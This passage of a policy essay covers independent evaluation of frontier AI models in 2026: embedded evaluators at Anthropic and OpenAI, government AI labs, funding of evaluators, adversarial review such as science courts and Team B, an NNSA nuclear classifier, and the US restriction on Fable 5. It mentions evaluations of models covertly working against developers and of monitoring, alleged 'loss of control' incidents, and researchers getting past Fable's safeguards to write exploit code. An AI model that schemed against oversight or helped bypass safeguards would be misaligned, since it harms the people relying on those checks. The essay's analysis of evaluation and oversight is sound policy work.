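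In November, three weeks after Anthropic announced the new access, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

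Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure about it. Such evidence most needs independent review, but the public can't review what it can't see. Embedding has therefore narrowed the information gap between Anthropic and METR much more than the gap between Anthropic and a legislator who has to choose a threshold. A law could give officials the unredacted report in confidence, which would answer Anthropic's stated objection because it would not help the company's competitors.

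There is some evidence that METR can criticise Anthropic and remain one of its evaluators. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and at first concluded that the section on automated research did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. Anthropic gave METR more access afterwards. However, the model was already on sale when METR criticised the report, so the criticism did not prevent a launch.

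### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak wrote that the company told him, only verbally and without details, that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied ever sharing company secrets.

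Wang said OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email inbox. According to her account in Financial Express, the company had given her that access for recruiting, she had asked the IT department to remove it, and she had immediately reported opening a sensitive message by mistake.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that all three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, with a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they had described. It told NPR that they had violated the policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with outside evaluators. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and said it agreed with the researchers' recommendations on outside assessment.

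OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't judge who is right. Both accounts may be partly true. The researchers wrote that the company had been making up its policies during the investigation, and in those conditions a manager can see a violation in what an employee considers normal practice. Either way, staff who don't know what they may say to an outsider will say less, and an evaluator who gets only documents may never learn which ones to ask for. METR proposed in mid-October that developers allow evaluators to interview staff privately.

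### OpenAI's agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they will have these tasks:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, and will separately test its monitoring.
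- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training.

Six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms of the agreement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish anything based on conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a weekend, but the logs are missing and OpenAI won't confirm the story, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and that this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes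 the right to explain such limits as an essential part of the agreement.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. He notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord without mentioning Altman's pledge. He thinks Goodfire's role, which mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, looks a lot like contract work.

These first projects concern alignment and safeguards. They will help show whether a model misbehaves, but none mainly checks whether it has crossed a cyber or weapons threshold. An evaluator assigned to a single training run may also miss most incidents. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI at about the same time, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

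### Two government laboratories

A government laboratory doesn't need a developer's money, and it can keep secrets that a non-profit can't. The British and American laboratories started with similar aims but now differ a great deal.

| | UK AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Roughly $80–90 million a year | $10 million a year, plus about $5 million a year from a two-year loan |
| Staff | More than three times CAISSI's | Small, but technically strong |
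| Power over developers | None | None |
| Publication | Publishes test results | Stopped publishing model assessments in June 2026 |

Reports of CAISI's budget differ because one includes a temporary loan. The Associated Press story in La Nación gives the yearly allocation of $10 million. Transformer gives about $15 million because it adds $5 million a year from a $10 million federal technology fund loan spread over two years. The comparisons with Britain are also roughly consistent. If $10 million is one-eighth of the British budget, that budget is $80 million, and Transformer's "almost six times" $15 million puts it a little under $90 million. For planning, $10 million is the safer figure because the loan runs out.

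Neither UK AISI nor the American centre can compel a developer to hand over a model, but UK AISI has achieved more without that power. Transformer points out that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from the American centre. UK AISI also works with Britain's cyber security agency, and its chief technology officer advises the prime minister.

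In 2026 the American government briefly put export controls on Mythos and Fable, which was much like enforcing a capability threshold. CAISI seems to have tested the model days earlier. According to Transformer, its findings had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among officials and business leaders with access to the president. The administration's order to stop publishing came in the same month that Congress was considering a bill to raise the centre's funding to $20 million. An earlier draft of another bill would have authorised $100 million.

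British ministers have influence over their laboratory too. In February 2025 they renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government was also seeking investment from AI companies, and signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic that month and with OpenAI in July. Officials who hope a company will open a London office have some reason not to publish test results that embarrass it. Some members of the US Congress have considered moving CAISSI out of the Commerce Department because that department's main job is to promote growth.

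### Who should pay

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to pay. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. That averages at least $200 million a year each, or at least 20 times CAISSI's yearly allocation. Anthropic acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes the company as saying that in the long term the money "should come from pooled or government sources".

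On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter saying that an independent evaluator should not belong to a frontier developer, have other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on its findings. Accenture probably fails the second condition, because in December 2025 it and Anthropic had announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. With revenue of about $70 billion a year, Accenture could afford to lose the evaluation contract, but losing the wider partnership would hurt it more.

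METR relies on donations instead of company money, though donors can have their own views about AI. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. METR also accepts free computing from developers, but this looks like a smaller problem than its dependence on them for access to unreleased models. The $400,000 of credits for the Hugging Face inquiry equals less than 1% of the new commitments, so METR could have bought them, but it cannot buy access to an unreleased model if the developer refuses.

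In July 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body funded largely by the industry, on the model of FINRA. Tech Trenches' critical essay *We Pay You to Slow Us Down* quotes him as writing that the money "would need to be substantial and likely mostly come from industry". Developers would at first share models up to 30 days before release, and passing the assessment could later become mandatory for the American market. The body would set and update the thresholds for which models count as frontier models. Its board would include independent experts and open-source representatives but no lab executives. It would develop its first tests in consultation with the developers and only "eventually" build secret ones of its own.

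FINRA shows that industry money can support a large regulator. Its operating revenue in 2024 was $1.62 billion, including $958.8 million in regulatory fees from the firms it oversees. Its record of disciplining powerful members is weaker. Andrew Tuch, a law professor at Washington University, reviewed its disciplinary cases from 2008 to 2013 and found that it had sanctioned only 18 investment bankers, none of them for advising on a public merger or a registered offering. The low number could mean that there were few offences, but Tuch judged the system a failure.

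Hassabis's plan is better than letting each developer hire its own evaluator, because a company that must pay the same fee whatever the result can't punish an unfavorable report by switching evaluators. The early tests are a bigger weakness than the funding. A developer that helps design a cyber test knows which tools and tasks it includes, and can train its model with them in mind or argue for easier ones. Volkswagen's engineers also knew exactly what the laboratory test involved. Tech Trenches recommends secret tests from the first day and public money instead of fees.

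Public funding has its own weakness, because a legislature can provide very little, as it has for CAISSI. A levy fixed in law would avoid both problems. At 0.1% of revenue, a company earning $65 billion a year would pay $65 million, more than four times CAISSI's budget this year. The law would also have to protect publication, since a well-funded laboratory that can't publish is little help to outsiders. It could require the laboratory to publish each assessment within a fixed time, remove only hazardous or confidential details, and state, as METR does, how much its conclusions depend on what it removed.

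## Organised expert challenge: science courts, Team B and funded opponents

A laboratory that accepts a developer's conclusion that its model is below a threshold may have stopped looking for problems too early. Another remedy is to give someone the job of proving the developer wrong. Governments have tried this with scientific disputes, intelligence estimates and electricity prices.

### Why opponents can bring out the truth

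Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that letting rival parties submit evidence only sometimes ensures that a decision-maker hears everything that matters. An official who understands the subject and each party's motives may not need rivals, because they will suspect a silent party of hiding something, as in Grossman's example of the boxes of apples. An official who lacks that understanding generally can't rely on rivals unless the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, in which case competition between them can make up for what the official doesn't know.

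Suppose a developer has 50 test reports, five of them alarming, and sends ten reassuring ones to a trusting official who reads whatever arrives. A second developer that also wants a high threshold would leave out the same five, while an opponent who wants a low threshold would send them. With the opponent's submission, the official would see only 15 of the 50 reports, but these would include every alarming one, so even a trusting official would learn about the danger.

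This works only if the opponent has access to the evidence. An opponent who sees ten of the 50 reports, picked at random, has a 31% chance of seeing none of the alarming ones. If the developer picks the ten, the opponent will probably see none. Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, study parties with exactly opposed preferences who can each run their own experiments. If the question has only two answers, such as above or below a threshold, the official learns the truth in every equilibrium unless both parties are indifferent to how much the official learns. This result doesn't apply to an opponent who can't run the model, and so can't run the experiments.

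Opponents may also search harder than a neutral investigator. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) shows why. For example, suppose an official will raise a threshold if the only evidence favours raising it, lower it if the only evidence favours lowering it, and otherwise leave it alone. Searching for either kind of evidence costs $10,000 and succeeds half the time. The official can't see how hard anyone searched, so the searchers' pay can depend only on the decision.

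A neutral investigator who earns a bonus whenever the threshold moves has a 50% chance of earning it after one search. A second search leaves the chance at 50%, because it may turn up evidence that cancels the first, so no bonus, however large, makes it worthwhile. An investigator who found both kinds of evidence would also gain by hiding one. A bonus for leaving the threshold alone would reward doing nothing. The official could instead hire two advocates, paying one only if the threshold rises and the other only if it falls. If both search, each wins one time in four, and an advocate who doesn't search never wins. A prize of slightly more than $40,000 is enough to make both search when each search costs $10,000. *Partisan Advocates* extends this to contracts that also reward the information itself and finds that partisans are still cheaper to hire than impartial experts.

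### The science court

The American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an institution of this kind for scientific disputes in 1967. In 1976 he led a task force of a presidential advisory group that worked out a procedure, which Kantrowitz, Kennedy and Seitz (1976), in *The Science Court Experiment*, set out for other scientists. It would have run roughly as follows:

1. A government agency picks a policy dispute that turns partly on scientific facts, and pays for the hearing.
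2. Each side gets a case manager, an expert who believes in its position.
3. The two sides vet a panel of judges, who are able scientists from neighbouring fields with no stake in the dispute. A neutral referee runs the procedure.
4. Each case manager lists factual statements with the evidence for them, and the other accepts or challenges each one.
5. The case managers argue over the challenged statements in public and cross-examine each other.
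6. The judges publish their findings on those statements and make no recommendation about policy.

The fourth step may be the most useful, because experts who disagree about a policy often agree on most of the facts. According to Physics Today (1976), the task force had still not decided how much of the argument should be written or spoken, and it had no test case or timetable.

Minnesota nearly held a science court in 1977. Two electricity cooperatives were building a high-voltage line across farmland in the west of the state, and farmers feared for their health and resented losing land. Governor Rudy Perpich proposed a science court on the health question. The farmers also wanted to contest whether anyone needed the line and why it had to cross their farms, and they wanted construction to stop in the meantime. The cooperatives already had their permits and would not agree to that. The court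 never sat, the cooperatives finished the line, and protesters toppled some of its towers. Barry Casper, a physicist who had criticised Kantrowitz's idea, and Paul Wellstone, later a US senator, wrote a history of the dispute.

The federal government never adopted the science court either. Critics such as Casper doubted that anyone could separate facts from values so neatly and worried that a panel's verdict would carry more authority than the evidence deserved. Minnesota also showed that a party has no reason to take part if it already has what it wants. A regulator with the power to approve AI models could avoid this problem by withholding approval until the developer took part.

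### Team B

In 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, thought official estimates of Soviet nuclear forces were too low. It had some grounds, since analysts in the mid-1960s had wrongly predicted that Moscow would not try to match the number of American missiles. The board wanted outsiders to analyse the same secret data. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, put the idea off, but his successor, George Bush, agreed to it in 1976.

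The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) states that board members helped to form three outside panels, known together as Team B, and took an active part in choosing their members. Two panels dealt with technical questions, and the third, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives. The Pipes panel's report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), states that its members were "deliberately selected" from analysts with a "more somber view" of the threat than the official one. At the panel's first meeting, according to the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), Pipes handed out a letter from a board member explaining the purpose of the exercise.

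Pipes's panel worked for twelve weeks, which it admitted was too short. It concluded that Soviet leaders wanted superiority in every branch of the military, believed they could fight and win a nuclear war, and might expect to be strong enough within ten years to challenge the West directly.

The Senate committee thought outside review was legitimate, but found that the choice of members had "predetermined" the outcome. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan disagreed, writing that the purpose was to learn why the estimates had been too low, so it made sense to ask people who thought they had been. A similar exercise in 1962 might have called on people who had doubted the "missile gap", an imaginary Soviet lead in missiles. Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had judged the procedure without asking which side was right about the Soviet Union.

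Soviet archives and declassified files have since provided much of the answer. Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA analyst and diplomat, reviewed Team B's specific claims in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* and judged nearly all of them wrong.

| Subject | Team B's view in 1976 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire bombers by 1984 | 500 | 235 |
| Mobile defence against missiles | The Soviet Union would deploy one | It did not |
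| SS-20 medium-range missiles | Possible upgrade to intercontinental range | None upgraded |
| Military spending | No sign of economic limits | Moscow had just slowed its growth |

The official estimates were also wrong, mostly in the same direction. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) used Soviet records to check the accuracy of the first Soviet missiles with several independently aimed warheads. American intelligence had estimated their typical miss at about 470 metres, and lowered this to about 400 after Team B argued that the missiles were more accurate. The true figure was 650 to 700 metres, so the revision made the estimate worse. Garthoff thinks that new evidence, not Team B's arguments, drove such changes, so it is unclear how much Team B is to blame.

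The missile figures support Wallop's objection, but not his side of the argument. The Senate committee rated the technical panels the most rewarding part of the exercise because there was real give-and-take, but their amicable exchange about missile accuracy did not produce a correct figure. On Soviet intentions, the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* reports that Moscow had accepted by the late 1960s that its nuclear forces were there to deter. Soviet commanders had likewise misread the United States, taking its poorly protected missiles for first-strike weapons.

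NIPP's *Intelligence Report of Team B* (2025), from a think tank that favours strong nuclear forces, does not accept this verdict and credits Team B with exposing errors that American analysts still make. Its reprint of the report leaves out the sentence about how Team B's members were selected.

Choosing challengers for their views works if you know which way the official estimate is wrong. The errors in American estimates of Soviet missiles changed direction repeatedly. The 1957 forecast was up to 500 long-range missiles by mid-1961, when the real number was four. Estimates were too low in the mid-1960s and too high again in the late 1970s. People chosen to correct the last mistake were likely to make the next one worse. Garthoff thinks the 1976 exercise needed a more imaginative "Team C". A regulator setting capability thresholds would be similarly tempted to appoint alarmed experts after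 an incident and relaxed ones after a few quiet years. It would do better to appoint one of each and have people from neither camp judge between them.

The choice of debaters matters too. The intelligence agencies sent relatively junior specialists to argue with famous professors and generals. Exchanging written statements, as in the science court, would make rank count for less.

### Real dissent and assigned dissent

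Moynihan was right that challengers should believe what they argue. In a 2002 experiment, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues put 201 employees and managers into groups of three to make a business decision, and let them choose further information to read. Groups whose members all started with the same preference mostly chose information that supported it. Appointing a devil's advocate reduced this bias less than including someone who really disagreed. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that a sincere dissenter also prompted more original thinking than a devil's advocate did.

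Dissent can improve a group's decision even when the dissenter is wrong. In 2006 Schulz-Hardt's team asked 135 groups of three to choose between four job candidates, and divided the information so that no member could identify the best one alone. Groups that agreed beforehand on a wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups that disagreed did significantly better, even when every member had initially preferred a wrong candidate. An assigned critic is also better than none. In 1990 Charles Schwenk pooled earlier experiments and found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than relying on a single expert's plan.

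Other experiments resemble a regulator listening to experts more closely than these studies of groups of colleagues do. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues asked judges questions about a long story they were not allowed to read. The judges answered correctly 74% of the time when one adviser who had read the story argued for an assigned answer, which might be wrong, and 84% of the time when two advisers argued for opposite answers. The advisers could support their claims with quotations that the judges knew to be genuine. A regulator could match this only by letting both sides cite authenticated test logs.

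Access to information matters in laboratory experiments as well as in theory. In 2000, Michael Block and colleagues compared courtroom procedures and found that opposing parties uncovered hidden facts better than a neutral questioner when each knew something about what the other was hiding. The neutral questioner did better when only one party knew anything.

### Opponents with a permanent job

Most American states have a consumer advocate, a public office that represents households when an electricity company asks to raise its prices. The company knows its costs much better than the state commission that sets the prices, just as an AI developer knows its safeguards better than a regulator does. The advocate can demand the company's documents, question its witnesses under oath and submit its own calculation. The commission can then compare two detailed figures and ask why they differ.

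Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller found in 2014 that commissions in states with such advocates tended to allow utilities lower returns. States that were already tough on utilities may have been more likely to create the office, so the advocates may not explain the whole difference. Even so, a regulator can draw on much more information when a company's opponents can demand documents than when they can only comment on what the company chooses to publish.

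Opponents usually have less money and less to gain than the company. *Extremists into Truthtellers*, by Bonardi, Cadot and Cottier, models a company with a great deal at stake competing to influence a government against a consumer group with little at stake. California's payments to consumer groups in energy cases are one way to correct this imbalance, but someone has to decide who gets the money. From 1975 the Federal Trade Commission could pay outside groups to take part in its rulemaking. Critics complained that it favoured groups that agreed with its own staff. In 1980 Congress restricted the programme, capping what each participant could receive and reserving a share of the money for businesses that the rules would regulate. Like the board behind Team B, the commission chose the challengers while holding its own view of the answer. A legislature's audit office would be better placed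 to pick an AI regulator's opponents, with a budget that the regulator can't cut.

### Opposing review of AI safety claims

AI developers have begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report arguing that the risk of its models sabotaging people's work in ways that led to catastrophe was very low, though not negligible. METR reviewed the report and agreed with its conclusion but disputed some of the reasoning. Such scrutiny is useful, and METR was free to disagree, as it did at first over Anthropic's claims about automated research the following year. But nobody had hired METR to argue the other side, and an opponent would have had more reason than a reviewer to keep looking for flaws in a case that seemed plausible.

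Friendly review can fail badly, as it did with the *Nimrod*, a British military aircraft. One caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, although an independent adviser had supported its safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that the people who produced it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

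Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed in 2024 that regulators read each AI safety case alongside a "risk case", in which a separate team argues that the system is dangerous. Developers could object that these opponents would challenge everything and hold up releases. One answer is to pay opponents a modest fixed fee, plus a bonus for each challenge that the judges uphold. The regulator would then reward them for finding errors, whatever it decided about the threshold.

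### One claim under challenge

Suppose a developer claims its new model is below the cyber threshold, because it can't find an unknown flaw in widely used software and exploit it without human help. The model attacked 20 programs ten times each and failed all 200 times. An opponent gets the logs and the model with its filters off. The developer follows the science court's procedure and breaks its claim into statements.

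| Developer's statement | Opponent's answer |
|---|---|
| The model failed all 200 attempts | Accepted, after checking the logs |
| It had the tools a real attacker would have | Challenged: it had no debugger |
| 200 failures show that an attacker would fail too | Challenged: an attacker can try far more often |

The third dispute is mostly about arithmetic. If the model succeeded on average once in every 1,000 attempts, it would have an 82% chance of failing 200 times in a row, but an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer concedes the point. The judges order a new test of 2,000 attempts with a debugger, and both sides watch the test. It costs $100,000, at $50 an attempt.

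The model succeeds four times. Now the developer challenges the result, showing that three of the flaws were already in a public database when it trained the model, so the model may have remembered them. The judges agree and discard those three. They report that, with a debugger, the model found and exploited one previously unknown flaw in 2,000 attempts. One success in 2,000 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about one in 360 to one in 79,000, so a working attack might cost anywhere from $18,000 to $4 million.

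Each side has corrected the other, and the official has a more useful finding than "below the threshold". The judges have not decided whether a model with this ability should count as above the threshold. That decision depends partly on what attackers can already do without AI, and how cheaply, and perhaps neither the developer nor its opponent knows this.

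## Classified government knowledge of weapons hazards

Governments know some things about attackers that neither developers nor their opponents can find out. For nuclear weapons, they also hold most of the knowledge required to set a capability threshold. A developer can record every answer its model gives about weapons design, but governments classify much of the information needed to tell a dangerous answer from a useless one. A marking scheme that the developer's staff wrote from public sources would miss the answers that matter most, those that go beyond the sources. Anthropic has acknowledged that this secrecy makes nuclear risks hard for a private company to evaluate alone.

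### The nuclear classifier

In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for America's nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous answers out of Claude models in a secure environment. They then listed signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that allowed them to share it with Anthropic. Anthropic used it to build a classifier, a smaller AI system that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless.

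Anthropic, for its part, could not show the NNSA its customers' conversations, so it tested the classifier on invented ones, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA confirmed which were harmful. The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2% of the prompts correctly.

Those figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful. A set of 300 would have contained only about 80 harmless ones, and a classifier that wrongly flags 3.6% of harmless conversations would still flag none of those 80 about one time in twenty. Real weapons queries are far rarer in actual use than harmful prompts were in the test. If one nuclear conversation in a thousand is a real weapons query, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will raise about ten false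 alarms for every real query it catches.

In use, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. Anthropic cleared them with another system that reviews several flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

The arrangement worked without requiring Anthropic to learn why a sign was on the list or the NNSA to read anyone's chats. The published figures describe this safeguard, but they don't show how much the NNSA thought the models could help a weapons programme without it, which a threshold depends on.

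### Testing inside government

In November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute set up a group called TRAINS to test AI models for national security risks. Its first members included the National Security Agency, the Department of Energy with ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. They were to design tests together and attack models in joint exercises. The group continued after the change of president. NIST, the institute's parent agency, reported in a May 2026 update to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* that more than ten agencies were taking part, but did not say what they had found.

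That month the institute, now CAISI, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that the agreements let the institute test the companies' models in classified environments. The institute had already run more than 40 evaluations, according to The Decoder, and companies also give it versions with weaker safeguards. Transformer reported that the Commerce Department then removed its description of the agreements from its website without explanation.

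The British institute has close links with the security services. The cyber security agency it works with is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ became the institute's interim director in September 2025. The institute still publishes test results, so ties to an intelligence agency don't in themselves force a laboratory to keep its findings secret.

### A threshold made from two halves

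Suppose officials with security clearances write 100 questions for a nuclear threshold. Ten of them concern the steps where weapons programmes usually get stuck, and only the officials know which ten. Two models each answer 60 questions correctly, but the first gets none of the ten right and the second gets eight. A company that knew only the totals would rate the models equal, while the officials would see that the second is much more dangerous.

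The officials need the developer just as much, because the second model might get only two of the ten questions right if they asked each one once, but eight after the developer's engineers had given it better tools and let it try repeatedly. The developer should therefore supply a version without refusal training and people who know how to elicit its abilities. Those people would need clearances, or would have to prepare the model on unclassified practice questions. A minister or agency head would decide how many correct answers would put a model over the threshold, and the officials would then run and mark the real test.

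The officials should return a single verdict, because marks for each question would reveal to the developer, and to anybody who stole its records, which of the model's claims about weapons were true. But a developer told only that its model is "above" the threshold learns little about what to fix. The NNSA solved this problem by giving Anthropic a list of signs that showed what to block but not why.

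A developer can't easily argue for loosening a threshold it can't see. But when the threshold is classified, the state is the better-informed party, and it has its own interests. An intelligence agency might want a strict threshold because it would get the blame for an attack, or a lax one because it wants to use the models itself. The public also doesn't know how biased the agency is, whereas the regulator in the worked model knew its adviser's bias.

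### A secret threshold for cyber attacks

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that requires the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cyber defence agency CISA to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber ability, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. The director of the NSA decides whether a model scores high enough to be a "covered frontier model". Developers who take part give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government helps to choose these partners, but the order gives no criteria for doing so. The order also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. CAISI's parent agency has only a consulting role in the design.

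Secrecy has a purpose here, since a published benchmark would show adversaries which attacks the government can detect. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts this but objects to the lack of any outside check. The order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, and outsiders can't use freedom of information requests to get the criteria or the results. Researchers and smaller companies therefore can't know where the threshold is or whether the NSA applies it consistently. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that when the framework was finished in August, the White House would not disclose its contents or who had seen it.

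Large developers are better placed than start-ups to learn where the threshold lies. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had worked closely with the government for ten weeks as officials developed the approach in the order. It also promised them computing power, early access to models, and staff to work alongside their testers. Officials need this help, but a company whose cleared employees work with them can estimate the threshold well enough to aim just below it, which a start-up can't do.

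Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, warned that the government could use its say over partners against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already suing the Defense Department for labeling it a supply chain risk.

Cyber is also an odd place to begin, because the state's advantage there is much smaller than in nuclear weapons.

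| Danger | Who knows what makes an answer dangerous | What the state can add |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Mostly governments | Nearly the whole marking scheme |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Governments, universities and industry | Records of past weapons programmes, and what hostile groups have tried |
| Cyber attacks | Security companies, researchers, developers and intelligence agencies | What hostile states can do, and flaws nobody has published |
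| Automated AI research | Developers | Very little |

For automated research, the relevant facts are in developers' records of how much their models speed up their work, and a security clearance does not help anyone interpret them.

Even where the government knows more than developers, few people can use the knowledge. Clearances often take months, and CAISI is small. A tester who has seen the classified questions and can also elicit a model's best performance would be valuable to any developer. If a developer hired that tester, they couldn't lawfully repeat the questions but could still steer the company's preparation towards the right topics. Classified knowledge can also be wrong for a long time, as American estimates of Soviet missile accuracy were.

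### The restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after the order, the government stopped a frontier model for the first time. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the Fable release several times and that officials had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

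The evidence against Fable came from other companies. On Thursday Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, gave officials a report on how its researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* reports, citing one source, that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who raised concerns. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat* relays a Politico report that Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback. At least five other companies called senior officials.

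On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without further details. At 5.21 p.m. a letter imposed export controls barring all foreigners from using the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

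Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to find several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later reported that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and a rival's GPT-5.4. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but anyone with Amazon's report and access to the models could repeat the comparison. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings.

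Officials had some reason to restrict Fable, because it had Mythos's abilities underneath its filters, a serious engineering team had got past those filters, and a shutdown could be reversed but a successful attack could not. One person familiar with the officials' thinking told Axios that the restriction would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it. These reasons would justify a pause of a day or two to check whether other models could do the same, but they are weaker grounds for a ban that lasted until 30 June and covered allies and employees.

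The government had people who could have made that check at CAISSI, which seems to have just tested the model. But Transformer, citing Politico, lists seven officials who weighed in on the decision, and none were from CAISSI. CAISSI's director reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities, but he didn't hold technical meetings with Anthropic until the following Monday. Anthropic later wrote that CAISSI's researchers had tested both its old and its new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought highly of safeguards that officials had treated as a national security threat. Because CAISSI could no longer publish its assessments, the public has only Anthropic's account of what it concluded.

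Officials may have had better, secret grounds for the restriction. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model*, relaying Semafor, reports that the government suspected a group linked to China of having used the same bypass. Nobody has explained the basis for this suspicion. Anthropic disputed it and said that officials had never mentioned it in their conversations. Outsiders can't tell whether the suspicion was true, which would make the restriction much more reasonable than it looked, or false, in which case the secrecy protected a bad decision.

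An official described the government's threshold to Axios, saying that anything at "Mythos level or above" would have to go through the administration and that other models were not threats because they did not surpass that bar. This defines the threshold by a product instead of an ability, so a rival can't tell whether its model has reached the threshold without running Mythos. It also leaves open how badly a safeguard must fail before a restricted ability counts as released, which is the question that caused the dispute.

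Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The proposal scores a bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. These criteria are sensible, and Amazon's finding would apparently score low on the first. But the companies would be writing the standard for when the government should act against them. Officials could adopt the criteria and set the cut-offs themselves, using what they know about attackers' existing tools.

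*Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (The Indian Express, 2026), citing a letter that Reuters saw, reports that Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols and releases for future models. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners at first. Both arrangements move disagreements to before a release, when no customers can lose access to a model, so the next dispute about a threshold may leave less of a public record.

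### Checking the state

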